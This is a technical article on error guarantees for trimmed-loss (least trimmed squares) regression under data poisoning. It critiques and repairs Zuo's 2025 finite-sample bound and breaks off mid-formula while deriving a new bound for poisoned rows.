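# Finite-sample error guarantees for trimmed-loss regression on poisoned training data

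## Poisoned training data, trimmed regression and what a guarantee promises

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Statisticians faced a milder form of this problem long before machine learning, because faulty instruments and clerical errors can produce a few bad rows that ruin a fitted model. One of their remedies was the trimmed-loss method, which fits the model to the examples with the smallest losses and discards the rest, in the hope of removing the bad ones. Robust statistics now treats both honest errors and deliberate attacks as contamination, and Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, lists data poisoning among the reasons for studying it.

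Trimming is an attractive defence because it doesn't need a list of known attacks. But an attacker who expects it can plant rows that a trimmed fit will keep. An error guarantee bounds the harm such rows can do. How useful the bound is depends on which attackers it covers, what it assumes about the clean data, and whether anyone can compute it.

### Least squares and the trimmed fit

A regression dataset has n rows. Row i holds p input features, written $x_i$, and a response $y_i$. The linear model is

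$$y_i = x_i^\top \beta^* + e_i,$$

where $\beta^*$ is the unknown vector of true coefficients and $e_i$ is noise with standard deviation σ. For any candidate $\beta$, the residual $r_i(\beta) = y_i - x_i^\top\beta$ is the gap between the observed response and the predicted one. Ordinary least squares picks the $\beta$ with the smallest sum of squared residuals over all n rows. Least trimmed squares (LTS), which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984, counts only the h smallest:

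$$\hat\beta_{\text{LTS}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_{i=1}^{h} r^2_{(i)}(\beta), \qquad r^2_{(1)} \le r^2_{(2)} \le \dots \le r^2_{(n)}.$$

The sum omits the remaining m = n − h rows. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst, 2008) points out that minimizing this sum amounts to searching all sets of h rows for the one whose least-squares fit has the smallest sum of squared residuals.

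The five clean rows (x, y) = (1, 2.1), (2, 3.9), (3, 6.0), (4, 8.1) and (5, 9.9) lie close to the line y = 2x, and least squares with an intercept gives a slope of 1.98. If an attacker adds a sixth row at (10, 0), the slope falls to −0.30. The added row is a leverage point (a row with extreme features), and it pulls the line so close to itself that its residual is smaller than that of the clean row at x = 5 (3.3 against 5.1 in absolute value). An analyst who deleted the worst-fitted row and refitted would therefore remove that clean row and get a slope of −0.40.

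Exact LTS with h = 5 compares the least-squares fits to the six possible sets of five rows. The set without the planted row has a sum of squared residuals of 0.036, and the best of the other five has 32.3, so LTS returns the slope of 1.98. A program that starts from the least-squares line and alternates between selecting the five best-fitted rows and refitting stops at a local minimum with a slope of −0.40.

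With more features than retained rows, plain LTS has no usable solution. Alfons, Croux and Gelper (2013), in *Sparse Least Trimmed Squares Regression for Analyzing High-Dimensional Large Data Sets*, added a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets most of them to exactly zero:

$$\hat\beta_{\text{sparse LTS}} = \arg\min_\beta \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{h} r^2_{(i)}(\beta) + h\lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p} |\beta_j| \right\}.$$

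The analyst chooses λ, the strength of the penalty. When h = n, nothing is trimmed and the formula becomes the lasso, the standard method for sparse regression.

### What the attacker may do

Nearly all the theory assumes that the clean sample is independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Every clean row is drawn from the same distribution and, given that distribution, some rows provide no information about the others. Attack models differ in how the attacker then corrupts the sample.

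The strongest contamination model in common use is ε-corruption, which Kamath calls strong contamination. The adversary inspects the clean sample, then replaces any ε fraction of its rows with arbitrary values. The adversary can therefore choose which clean rows to remove and tailor each planted row to the clean data.

An attacker who can only add rows is weaker than one who can replace them. Adding ten rows to ninety clean ones and replacing ten rows out of a hundred both produce 10% contamination, but an attacker who replaces rows can also remove the ten clean rows that were most informative about the slope. Someone who publishes web pages for a crawler to collect is mostly adding rows. The classical model of addition is Peter Huber's from 1964, in which each row comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − ε and otherwise from a distribution the attacker chooses.

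Huber's attacker also has to commit before seeing the data, and its planted rows must be independent draws. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) distinguishes this attacker from an oblivious adversary, which fixes its corruptions in advance but may coordinate the planted rows.

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that any method that withstands an oblivious adversary, which commits in advance, can be made to withstand the matching adaptive one, which sees the sample first. This is done by collecting a larger dataset and running the method on a random subsample. In their theorem, the size of the larger dataset grows with the fourth power of n, the number of rows the original method needs. For a method that needs 1,000 rows, n⁴ is a trillion, before constants and logarithmic factors. Some of this increase is unavoidable.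 They cite a testing problem where n rows suffice against an oblivious adversary who adds rows, while the adaptive version requires on the order of $n^{4/3}$. So a bound proved for an oblivious attacker does not carry over, at the same n, to an adaptive one.

Response-only corruption is another restriction, under which the attacker may change y but not the features. In the example, the attacker could not produce the row at x = 10, but could still change the response at x = 5 from 9.9 to 0, which makes the least-squares line through the five rows completely flat. Some robust versions of the lasso are built for this case, and Alfons and colleagues note that they can handle outliers in the response but fail against leverage points.

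These distinctions decide what any method could achieve. Under Huber's model with a constant ε, consistent estimation is impossible, as *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) observes: some error remains however many rows arrive. Yet if the corruption of each response is independent of that row's features, the error can shrink to zero even when corrupted rows are the majority, according to *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025). (That paper also uses the word "oblivious", for a much weaker attacker than the one in Blanc and Valiant's main example.)

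### The breakdown point

The oldest finite-sample guarantee for trimming concerns total failure. David Donoho and Huber proposed the measure in 1983. The breakdown point of an estimator on a given dataset Z is the smallest fraction of rows whose replacement can push the estimate beyond every limit:

$$\varepsilon^*(\hat\beta; Z) = \min\left\{ \frac{k}{n} : \sup_{\tilde Z} \|\hat\beta(\tilde Z)\| = \infty \right\},$$

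where $\tilde Z$ ranges over all datasets that differ from Z in k rows. For least squares the value is 1/n. In the six-row example, every unit by which the attacker lowers the planted response takes another 0.115 off the slope, and a response of −1,000 would bring it to about −115. Plain LTS, with the best choice of h, reaches $(\lfloor (n-p)/2 \rfloor + 1)/n$, close to one half when p is small beside n. *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* (2022) gives this as the highest value open to any regression estimator that transforms properly when the data are shifted along a linear function of the features.

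For sparse LTS, Alfons and colleagues proved that the breakdown point is

$$\frac{n-h+1}{n}.$$

The recommended setting keeps three quarters of the rows, which gives a breakdown point of about 25%. The breakdown point does not depend on the number of features, so the result holds even with far more features than rows. The lasso has a breakdown point of 1/n, despite its penalty on large coefficients.

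The proof is short and needs few assumptions. If the attacker replaces at most n − h rows, at least h clean rows remain. Setting all coefficients to zero leaves residuals equal to the responses, so the objective at zero is at most h times the largest squared clean response. Any coefficient vector whose penalty alone exceeds that amount has a larger objective than zero does, so it cannot be the minimiser. The fit therefore stays within a limit that does not depend on the planted rows. If the attacker replaces n − h + 1 rows, every set of h rows contains at least one planted row. The attacker can then put all the planted rows on one steep line, so far out that missing even one adds more to the objective than misfitting all the clean data, and the estimate follows that line.

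Nothing here requires i.i.d. rows, Gaussian noise or even a correct linear model. The conclusion is correspondingly weak. The limit in the proof is

$$\|\hat\beta\| \le \frac{h \max_i y_i^2 + 1}{\lambda}.$$

With h = 5, clean responses no larger than 9.9 and λ = 0.1, the limit is about 4,900, for data with a true slope of 2. Counting the penalty at its full weight hλ tightens the limit to 980, which is no more useful. The limit applies to the size of the fitted coefficients and does not involve $\beta^*$. An estimator that ignored the data and always returned zero would never break down by this definition.

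### How large the error gets before breakdown

The maximum bias curve is a finer measure than the breakdown point. It gives the worst error that a fraction ε of contamination can cause when the sample is unlimited, and the breakdown point is the ε at which the curve goes to infinity. Berrendero and Zamar (1995), in *On the Maxbias Curve of Residual Admissible Robust Regression Estimates*, derived the curve for LTS under Huber's model, and the worst attack follows from their argument. The attacker places all the planted rows exactly on a rival regression surface. Choosing the rival surface fits those rows perfectly but the clean rows badly, while trimming the planted rows means keeping more clean rows with larger residuals. The error is greatest when both fits give the same value of the objective, because if the rival surface is any further away, the estimator returns to the clean fit.

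The table shows the values of their formulas for Gaussian noise and independent Gaussian features with unit variance. The error is the distance between the fitted and true coefficients, in multiples of σ. The second estimator, least median of squares, minimises the median squared residual. Both estimators have a breakdown point of 50%.

| Contaminated share | LTS keeping half the rows | Least median of squares |
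|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 40% | 13 | 6.5 |

An error of 13σ at 40% contamination is compatible with a breakdown point of 50%. More data would not reduce the error, since the calculation already assumes an infinite sample. An attacker can cause this error just by adding rows, without seeing the data.

Distant outliers are also easy to handle in simulations. Riani, Atkinson and Perrotta (2014), in *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression*, compared five estimators with 50% breakdown while moving a group of outliers past the clean data. The methods behaved alike when the groups were far apart but differed markedly when the groups were close. Riani et al. also describe an earlier simulation of LTS in which the bias was negligible for outliers very near the line or very far from it, and appreciable only in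 between.

Alfons and colleagues saw the same thing with sparse LTS. They used 100 rows and 1,000 features, trimmed a quarter of the rows and contaminated 10%. With far-off leverage points, sparse LTS had a root mean squared error of 0.71 on fresh clean responses, compared with 2.53 for the lasso and 0.50 for an oracle that knows $\beta^*$. On uncontaminated data its error was 0.74, so those outliers did it no harm. The researchers then tried a tight cluster of outliers and gradually increased the size of its false responses. The error of sparse LTS began near the oracle's, jumped at one point to a level between those of the lasso and another non-trimming method, and then came back down. Contamination was well under half the breakdown point throughout, and the outliers were drawn from a fixed recipe, whereas an attacker would deliberately look for outliers that cause such a jump.

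### Rates, explicit bounds and certificates

Error guarantees described as "provable" or "certified" vary widely in practical value.

Much of the modern theory consists of rates. For the centre of a d-dimensional Gaussian cloud with unit variance in every direction, under ε-corruption with ε below one quarter, Kamath reports that an estimator called the Tukey median has error at most

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{d/n} + \varepsilon\right)$$

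with probability at least 95%. The first term is the ordinary cost of a finite sample and the second is the cost of contamination. The rate is informative about scaling. The geometric median, a simpler alternative, can suffer an error that grows like $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, which is far worse in high dimension. But the O stands for a constant factor that the statement leaves out. With d = 100, n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the expression in brackets is 0.11. If the constant is 1, the error is at most 0.11; if it is 50, the limit is 5.5. Kamath sets most constants aside deliberately and grants that they may matter in practice.

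A finite-sample bound with explicit constants removes that gap because it holds with a stated probability at the actual n and specifies every numerical factor. Zuo (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of the performance of the penalized least trimmed squares*, gives such a bound for the prediction error of sparse LTS, meaning the average squared difference between fitted and true regression values on the rows the fit keeps. The bound can be computed from n, p, h, σ and the size of the true coefficients $\beta^*$, but in a real application σ and $\beta^*$ are unknown. Zuo suggests replacing σ with an estimate that is unlikely to fall below it. The size of $\beta^*$ remains in the formula, so the bound can be calculated for assumed values but its value for the actual dataset may still be unknown.

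A computable certificate is a guarantee whose value can be calculated from the dataset in hand, with no unknown constants. *Maximum Bias Curves for Robust Regression with Non-Elliptical Regressors* (Berrendero and Zamar, 2001) partly achieves this with what it calls a bias bound. When σ is unknown, substituting a robust estimate into the formula for the maximum bias can give a limit that is too low. For example, if 10% of the data in a standard normal sample is placed at 0.15, the median moves by 0.1397, exactly the theoretical maximum for σ = 1. But the contamination also shrinks the robust estimate of σ to 0.88, which gives a limit of 0.1232, below the true error. A valid bound must also allow for the attacker's effect on the scale estimate. For least median of squares, this raises the multiplier from 0.83 to 1.07 at 10% contamination, and from 2.7 to 8.0 at 30%.

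Even then, the analyst has to supply ε and the shape of the clean feature distribution, and the bound is valid only as n goes to infinity. Berrendero and Zamar left finding a bound based only on the data as an open problem. Related work on confidence sets, which are regions computed from the data that contain the true value with a stated probability, is also limited. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) notes that under contamination they have received considerably less attention than estimation.

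The breakdown theorem did not need i.i.d. data, but bounds on the size of the error generally rely on that assumption. One reason is that it makes noise cancel. Zuo assumes independent Gaussian noise with a common σ, so the noise has little correlation with any single feature, and the sum of squared noise over any fixed set of h rows stays close to hσ². The i.i.d. assumption also makes subsets of the clean rows resemble the whole. In the theory Kamath surveys, every sufficiently large subset of a clean Gaussian sample has nearly the right mean and covariance, so an attacker cannot do much harm merely by choosing which clean rows remain.

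Dependence between rows weakens both steps. Suppose 1,000 rows contain only 100 distinct rows, each copied ten times, as happens with text on the web. If all 1,000 noise terms were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.032σ. With only 100 independent terms, it is 0.1σ. Using n = 1,000 would therefore understate this part of the error by a factor of about 3.2, and one could not detect the mistake from the formula.

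## Zuo's 2025 error bound for trimmed regression with a sparsity penalty

The breakdown point of sparse LTS gives no useful bound on its error. Zuo sought to derive one for a fixed sample size, motivated by medical studies with thousands of features and only tens or hundreds of patients. Zuo presents the resulting bounds as the first of this kind for LTS, although an error bound for sparse LTS was published in 2018.

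Both of Zuo's main theorems assume independent Gaussian noise in all n rows (assumption A). This rules out poisoning, because an attacker can give a planted row any response and so choose how far it falls from the true regression value. The theorems therefore show how much trimming reduces accuracy on clean data. Measuring its benefit under attack requires a separate calculation with extra terms.

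Zuo treats the features as fixed numbers and scales each feature column so that its mean square over the n rows is at most one. The estimator is sparse LTS with the squared residuals divided by n and a penalty of $\lambda\|\beta\|_1$, where $\|\beta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. (This λ is h/n times the one in Alfons and colleagues' formula. Zuo also allows a second penalty on the squared coefficients, which plays no part in what follows.)

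### The basic inequality

Let $\hat K$ be the set of h rows that the fit keeps, and let $K^*$ be the h rows with the smallest squared noise. At the true coefficients the residuals are just the noise terms, so $K^*$ is the set that trimming would keep there. The fitted vector $\hat\beta$ minimises the objective, so its value cannot exceed the value at $\beta^*$:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i\in\hat K}(y_i-x_i^\top\hat\beta)^2+\lambda\|\hat\beta\|_1\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i\in K^*}e_i^2+\lambda\|\beta^*\|_1 .$$

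Now write $\Delta=\hat\beta-\beta^*$, replace $y_i$ by $x_i^\top\beta^*+e_i$ and expand the square. Rearranging gives Zuo's Lemma 3.1:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i\in\hat K}(x_i^\top\Delta)^2\;\le\;\frac2n\sum_{i\in\hat K}e_i\,x_i^\top\Delta\;+\;\frac1n\Big(\sum_{i\in K^*}e_i^2-\sum_{i\in\hat K}e_i^2\Big)\;+\;\lambda\big(\|\beta^*\|_1-\|\hat\beta\|_1\big).$$

The left side is the prediction error, summed over the kept rows and divided by n. The argument so far involves no randomness, so the inequality holds for any dataset. The main task is to bound the right side.

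The first term on the right measures how far the noise happens to line up with the features among the kept rows. It is at most $\|\Delta\|_1$ times the largest value, over the p features, of

$$\left|\frac2n\sum_{i\in\hat K}e_i x_{ij}\right|.$$

If the rows are fixed in advance, this is easy to bound, because independent noise mostly cancels. But $\hat K$ depends on the noise, because the fit selects rows by their residuals. In some of the sets it might select, the noise will correlate unusually strongly with a feature.

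### The union over all subsets

Zuo deals with this by requiring the limit to hold for every possible set of h rows at once. There are

$$L=\binom{n}{h}$$

of them. For one set and one feature, the chance that the quantity above exceeds a threshold q is at most $2\exp(-nq^2/8\sigma^2)$. The chance that any of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so the chance of a failure anywhere is at most $2pL\exp(-nq^2/8\sigma^2)$. Setting this equal to δ/2 gives the first constant,

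$$q_1=2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log(4pL/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The other half of δ pays for a limit on the middle term of the basic inequality, the difference between two sums of squared noise. Zuo bounds each sum by a standard tail inequality for chi-squared variables, again over all L sets, which leads to

$$q_2=2\sqrt{\ell}\,\big(\sqrt h+\sqrt{\ell}\big),\qquad \ell=\log(4L/\delta).$$

The analyst must set the penalty to λ = 2q₁. Theorem 3.1 then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

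$$\frac1n\sum_{i\in\hat K}(x_i^\top\Delta)^2\;\le\;4q_1\|\beta^*\|_1+\frac{2\sigma^2q_2}{n}.$$

Every constant is explicit, so it takes only a calculator to see how large the bound is. Take n = 1000 rows, p = 2000 features and δ = 0.05. Trimming 100 rows leaves h = 900, and L is then about 6 × 10¹³⁹, with a natural logarithm of 321.9. The bound is about

$$3.5\,\sigma^2+6.5\,\sigma\|\beta^*\|_1 .$$

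| Rows trimmed | log L | Multiplier of σ‖β*‖₁ | Added term, in units of σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.24 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 1.55 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 53.9 | 2.90 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 321.9 | 6.54 | 3.47 |

With no trimming, the method is the lasso, $\hat K$ and $K^*$ both contain every row, and the added term is zero. The 1.24 is a little loose, since a standard lasso bound in *High-Dimensional Statistics* gives 0.82 at the same n, p and δ. In the kind of study Zuo has in mind, with 100 patients, 2,000 features and a quarter of the rows trimmed, the bound rises to about 5.0σ² + 9.2σ‖β*‖₁.

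To judge whether these numbers are large, we can compare them with the error of a "fit" that ignores the data and sets every coefficient to zero. Given Zuo's scaling of the columns, the zero fit's prediction error is at most $\|\beta^*\|_1^2$. With 100 of 1,000 rows trimmed, Theorem 3.1 gives a smaller bound only when $\|\beta^*\|_1$ is above about 7σ. Even then, the zero fit's actual error can still be smaller than the theorem's bound. For example, if ten true coefficients equal σ, the rest are zero, and the features are uncorrelated with mean square one, the theorem's bound is 69σ², while the zero fit's error is about 10σ².

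The penalty is also a problem. At λ = 2q₁, which is about 3.3σ here, it shrinks each coefficient towards zero by roughly 1.8σ when the kept features are nearly uncorrelated. Any coefficient smaller than that is set to zero, including all ten in the example. An analyst who followed the theorem's prescription on this dataset would therefore get a fit very close to the zero fit.

### More rows do not help

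One would expect a bound like this to improve as data accumulate. It doesn't if the analyst trims a fixed fraction of the rows, because log L then grows in proportion to n. Writing m for the number of trimmed rows, a lemma in *High-Dimensional Statistics* gives the upper half of

$$m\log\frac nm\;\le\;\log L\;\le\;m\log\frac{en}{m},$$

and the lower half follows from multiplying out the binomial coefficient. With m = 0.1n, log L lies between 0.23n and 0.33n. The n inside the logarithm's growth cancels the n in the denominator of q₁, and the multiplier of σ‖β*‖₁ settles at 6.45. A thousand rows had already brought it to 6.54. At the usual setting for sparse LTS, which trims a quarter, the limit is about 4.8σ² + 8.5σ‖β*‖₁ however many rows arrive. Without trimming, going from a thousand rows to a million would cut the multiplier from 1.24 to 0.04.

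Zuo remarks that the theorem essentially recovers the lasso's rate, $\sqrt{\log p/n}$, provided that log L is of no higher order than log p. This condition is severe. In the running example, log p is 7.6, and trimming a single row already makes log L equal to 6.9. With 100 rows trimmed, the dataset would need more than 10¹³⁹ features for L to be no larger than p. The bound does shrink if the trimmed fraction goes to zero as the number of rows grows, but it shrinks slowly. With a million rows, 2,000 features and only 1,000 rows trimmed, the multiplier is about 1.0, which is about 26 times its value without trimming.

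The bound's failure to shrink comes from the proof rather than the estimator, at least when the number of features is fixed and there is no penalty. Zuo (2022), in *Asymptotics for the least trimmed squares estimator*, had already proved that on clean i.i.d. data the error of plain LTS falls like $1/\sqrt n$ while the trimmed fraction stays constant. Berenguer-Rico and Nielsen (2026), in *Least trimmed squares*, allow a range of contamination in a class of time-series models and find that LTS behaves in large samples like ordinary least squares applied to the good errors alone. Their result excludes the worst attacks under Huber's model, which leave LTS with a fixed error at any sample size, but it shows how far a union bound over all subsets can be from the estimator's usual behaviour.

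The union bound is wasteful because it treats the L sets as if each were a fresh chance for something to go wrong. Two sets of 900 rows out of 1,000 share at least 800 of them, so their sums are nearly the same. Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, studied this overlap for ordinary least squares. They asked how far the coefficients can move when someone deletes the k most damaging rows from a clean sample, and they call union bounds "overly conservative" for the purpose. For well-behaved data the dominant part of their limit, when k is at least comparable with p, is of order

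$$\frac kn\log\frac{en}{k},$$

whereas Zuo's argument leads to the square root of that expression. With 1% of the rows removed, the expression is 0.056 and its square root is 0.24.

The saving is real but it has limits. The general theorem of Azar and colleagues has an unspecified constant. A second version, for Gaussian features and noise, specifies the constants but requires

$$\sqrt{\frac{3k}{n}\log\frac{en}{k}}+\sqrt{\frac pn}<1 .$$

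At n = 1000 and k = 100, the first term is already 0.995, so the condition fails with even a single feature. They also proved that the worst-case shift does not vanish when k is a fixed fraction of n. For Gaussian noise and one feature with unit variance, their formula gives a worst-case shift of at least about 0.21σ when a tenth of the rows are removed.

Better accounting for overlap could make the constants in Zuo's theorem much smaller. The union bound allows the sum of the noise-feature products on the kept rows, divided by n, to reach 0.82σ. For a single Gaussian feature, even the worst choice of 100 rows to drop would bring that figure to only about 0.2σ. But because of the lower limit, any proof that covers every subset, including the most damaging one, will still leave an error that doesn't shrink. On clean data, the trimmed fit drops the rows with large residuals rather than choosing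 the most damaging subset, and if the noise is symmetric, the positive and negative residuals roughly offset each other. A proof of a shrinking bound has to use that selection rule.

### The price of robustness is zero

The estimator's gain in robustness over the lasso does not require the added term, $2\sigma^2q_2/n$, though Zuo describes the term as a tradeoff for that gain. At 3.5σ², it would be a large tradeoff.

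The term comes from the middle of the basic inequality,

$$\sum_{i\in K^*}e_i^2-\sum_{i\in\hat K}e_i^2 .$$

By definition, $K^*$ contains the h smallest squared errors. No other set of h rows can have a smaller sum, so the difference between the two sums is never positive and can be dropped. Zuo instead bounds the two sums separately, treating each as a chi-squared variable with h degrees of freedom. This is right for a set fixed in advance. With h = 900 and 1,000 rows, the squared errors in such a set would sum to about 900σ², whereas the 900 smallest sum to only about 561σ². The theorem still holds, because an upper bound on the larger sum also covers the smaller one, but the error bound includes an unnecessary term.

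Deleting the term brings further savings. The whole of δ is now available for the noise-feature products, and λ = 2q₁ is twice what the argument needs. With

$$q=2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2pL/\delta)}{n}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lambda=q,$$

the terms in $\|\hat\beta\|_1$ cancel and what remains is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i\in\hat K}(x_i^\top\Delta)^2\le 2q\,\|\beta^*\|_1 .$$

In the running example this is 3.3σ‖β*‖₁, about half of Zuo's first term, and there are no further terms. The noise also no longer has to be Gaussian, because that assumption was used only in the chi-squared step. The rest of the proof works for independent sub-Gaussian noise, meaning noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

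This theorem is better and its proof is shorter, but the bound is still weak. For the ten coefficients of size σ, it allows an error of 33σ², which is again more than the error from setting every coefficient to zero. Because q still contains the factor log L, the bound still does not shrink when the trimmed fraction is fixed.

### Errors on the rows that the fit drops

Both versions of the bound cover only the kept rows. Zuo's reason is that the objective uses only those rows' residuals. This restriction still matters to anyone who wants to use the fitted model.

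Suppose one feature is an indicator, equal to 1 for 100 of the 1,000 rows and 0 for the others, and its true coefficient is 5σ while all other coefficients are zero. The trimmed fit can either give the indicator a large coefficient or drop those 100 rows. At Zuo's penalty of 3.3σ, the true coefficient adds about 16σ² to the objective. Setting it to zero and trimming nearly all of those rows leaves an objective of only about 0.9σ², so the fit drops the group. The fit's predictions are then wrong by about 5σ for every member of the group, and the prediction error in Theorem 3.1 includes almost none of this.

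Even without an attacker, trimming can discard a small, unusual group in clean data. Trimming selects points only by their residuals, and the group's residuals are large under a fit that does not account for it. The sparsity penalty favors such a fit.

### From predictions to coefficients

Small prediction errors do not by themselves imply accurate coefficients. If two feature columns are identical, for example, raising one coefficient and lowering the other by the same amount changes no prediction. Theorem 3.2 therefore adds a condition called incoherence, which requires the feature columns to be nearly uncorrelated and to have mean squares close to one. For a positive integer k, every entry of the matrix

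$$\frac1n\sum_{i\in K}x_ix_i^\top$$

must lie within 1/(32k) of the corresponding entry of the identity matrix. Zuo requires this for every set K of h rows, with k at least as large as both s, the number of non-zero true coefficients, and (p − s)/20. The conclusion is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared estimation error is at most

$$\|\hat\beta-\beta^*\|_2^2\;\le\;\frac83\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i\in\hat K}(x_i^\top\Delta)^2+\frac{\zeta^2}{6k},\qquad \zeta=\frac{4\sigma^2q_2}{n\lambda}.$$

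The condition almost never holds. Zuo's model includes an intercept, which is a column of ones. Summing its squares over h rows and dividing by n gives h/n, which falls short of one by m/n. Incoherence therefore demands

$$\frac mn\le\frac1{32k}.$$

Since k is at least 1, the theorem allows trimming at most about 3% of the rows. With p = 2000 and s = 10, the requirement k ≥ (p − s)/20 makes k at least 100, which lowers the limit to one row in 3,200. If n is below 3,200, the theorem allows no trimming.

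A more basic problem is that Theorem 3.2 never applies when there are more features than rows, the case for which Zuo wrote it. Whatever the value of s, the two requirements on k together force k to be at least p/21. The off-diagonal entries in each row of the matrix are then so small that their absolute values add up to less than the diagonal entry, which makes the matrix invertible. But a p-by-p matrix built from h rows can be invertible only if p ≤ h.

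For random features equal to +1 or −1, *High-Dimensional Statistics* gives a sample size sufficient for incoherence. At k = 100, p = 2000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 680 million rows, which covers incoherence only for the full dataset, not for every subset.

Some of this can be repaired. The requirement k ≥ (p − s)/20 arises because Zuo's "price of robustness" term weakens a standard inequality in lasso theory. The inequality says that the absolute errors on the coefficients whose true value is zero add up to at most three times the total for the other coefficients. Zuo compensates for the weaker version by counting all p − s zero coefficients separately. Without the term, the standard inequality holds. A lemma in *High-Dimensional Statistics* then requires only k ≥ s, and it bounds the squared estimation error by twice the prediction error, instead of 8/3 times the prediction error plus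 a remainder. With s = 10, the intercept now permits trimming one row in 320.

Trimming three rows out of 1,000 is better than trimming none, but a defender who fears 10% contamination needs to trim 100. Dividing by h instead of n would make the intercept's own matrix entry exactly one, but other entries could still violate incoherence. Suppose a feature equals +1 in 500 rows and −1 in the other 500. Dropping 100 of the +1 rows gives it an average of −0.11 over the remaining 900. That average is also its matrix entry with the intercept, and incoherence allows an absolute value of at most 0.031. The condition is too strict because it requires near-perfect balance in every subset, although the fit uses only one.

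When there are fewer features than kept rows, Zuo notes a simpler argument that does not rely on incoherence. The squared estimation error is at most the prediction error divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix above, evaluated on the rows the fit kept. An analyst can compute this eigenvalue from the data. The bound weakens when the eigenvalue is small, which happens when some combination of features hardly varies among the kept rows.

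### What survives

With these repairs, the result is a correct finite-sample bound on the prediction error of sparse LTS over the rows it keeps. The bound assumes independent sub-Gaussian noise and no poisoned data, and it suits a dataset with a handful of trimmed rows and large true coefficients.

The bound also concerns the exact minimiser, which generally can't be computed in practice. Thormann, Vuong and colleagues (2026), in *Faster than Fast-LTS*, describe finding the exact LTS solution as a combinatorial problem whose computation is prohibitive. However, the proof uses minimality only once, to compare $\hat\beta$ with $\beta^*$, so the bound also covers any approximate fit whose objective is no higher than the objective at the true coefficients. A practical algorithm may well find such a fit, but nobody can check that it has without knowing $\beta^*$, and the output looks the same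 when the algorithm has stopped at a poor local minimum.

Zuo also claims that the minimiser is always unique. This is false for an intercept-only model with responses −2, −1, 1 and 2, h = 2 and a small penalty, where fits near −1.5 and 1.5 both minimise the objective. The error bounds still hold, because they apply to every minimiser.

As of February 2026, Zuo's paper was still a preprint with no journal reference. Its only version, dated 9 January 2025, does not include the corrections, and nobody appears to have published a reply. Zuo invites sharper bounds in the closing remarks.

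## A bound for the exact trimmed fit when some rows are poisoned

Zuo's theorems assume clean data, but the proof's opening comparison between the fit and β\* still works when an attacker controls some rows. Suppose m = εn rows have arbitrary features and responses, and the other h = n − m rows follow the linear model. The analyst trims exactly m rows and finds the exact minimiser $\hat\beta$ of the trimmed sum of squares among all vectors with $\|\beta\|_1\le\|\beta^*\|_1$. This limit replaces the sparsity penalty and matters only when there are many features. When n is far above p, the analyst can drop it and use plain LTS.

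The attacker may read the clean rows before writing the planted ones. For now, we assume the attacker can't choose which clean rows stay in the dataset. Someone who adds pages to a web crawl is in roughly this position.

### From trimming to an error limit

Let C be the set of clean rows and $\hat K$ the set of h rows that the fit keeps. At the true coefficients, the residuals of the clean rows are just their noise terms. Because β\* satisfies the constraint and C has exactly h rows, the minimiser could have chosen β\* and kept C. Its own kept loss is therefore no higher:

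$$\sum_{i\in\hat K} r_i(\hat\beta)^2\;\le\;\sum_{i\in C}e_i^2 .$$

The attacker controls nothing on the right side. The left side may include planted rows, but squared residuals are never negative, so deleting those rows can only make it smaller. With G for the clean rows that the fit keeps,

$$\sum_{i\in G} r_i(\hat\beta)^2\;\le\;\sum_{i\in C}e_i^2 .$$

Let D be the clean rows that the fit drops. The fit keeps h rows and there are h clean ones, so every planted row in the fit pushes out one clean row, and D has at most m rows. Writing $\Delta=\hat\beta-\beta^*$ as before, the residual of a clean row is $e_i-x_i^\top\Delta$. Expanding the square and cancelling the noise of the rows in G leaves

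$$\sum_{i\in G}(x_i^\top\Delta)^2\;\le\;2\sum_{i\in G}e_i\,x_i^\top\Delta\;+\;\sum_{i\in D}e_i^2 .$$

The left side measures how far the fitted predictions are from the true regression values on the kept clean rows. The sum of products on the right is the chance alignment between noise and features, which also appears in Zuo's inequality. The sum over D is the attacker's contribution. When a planted row that fits perfectly replaces a clean row with noise 3σ, the kept loss falls by 9σ², so the fit's loss on the remaining clean rows can be up to 9σ² higher than that of β\* without its total kept loss being higher.

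Turning this into a limit on the coefficients requires the clean rows to remain informative after some of them have gone. Define

$$\kappa=\min_{G,\,u}\;\frac1h\sum_{i\in G}(x_i^\top u)^2 ,$$

where u ranges over all directions of length one and G over all sets left by removing m clean rows. This is the curvature after removal. It measures how fast the loss rises as the coefficients move away from β\* in the least favourable direction, once the m rows with the most information about that direction are missing. Then

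$$\kappa\,\|\Delta\|_2^2\;\le\;\frac2h\sum_{i\in G}e_i\,x_i^\top\Delta+\frac1h\sum_{i\in D}e_i^2 .$$

Dividing by κ gives a bound on the estimation error. If κ is zero, there is no bound, because the coefficients can move in some direction without changing any prediction on the remaining rows.

### The size of the limit for Gaussian data

For independent standard Gaussian features, Gaussian noise and n far above p, every quantity in the inequality depends on one function. Let α = m/h = ε/(1 − ε) be the number of planted rows as a share of the clean ones, and let z be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds in absolute size with probability α. The largest α share of the squares then accounts for a fraction

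$$T=\alpha+2z\,\varphi(z)$$

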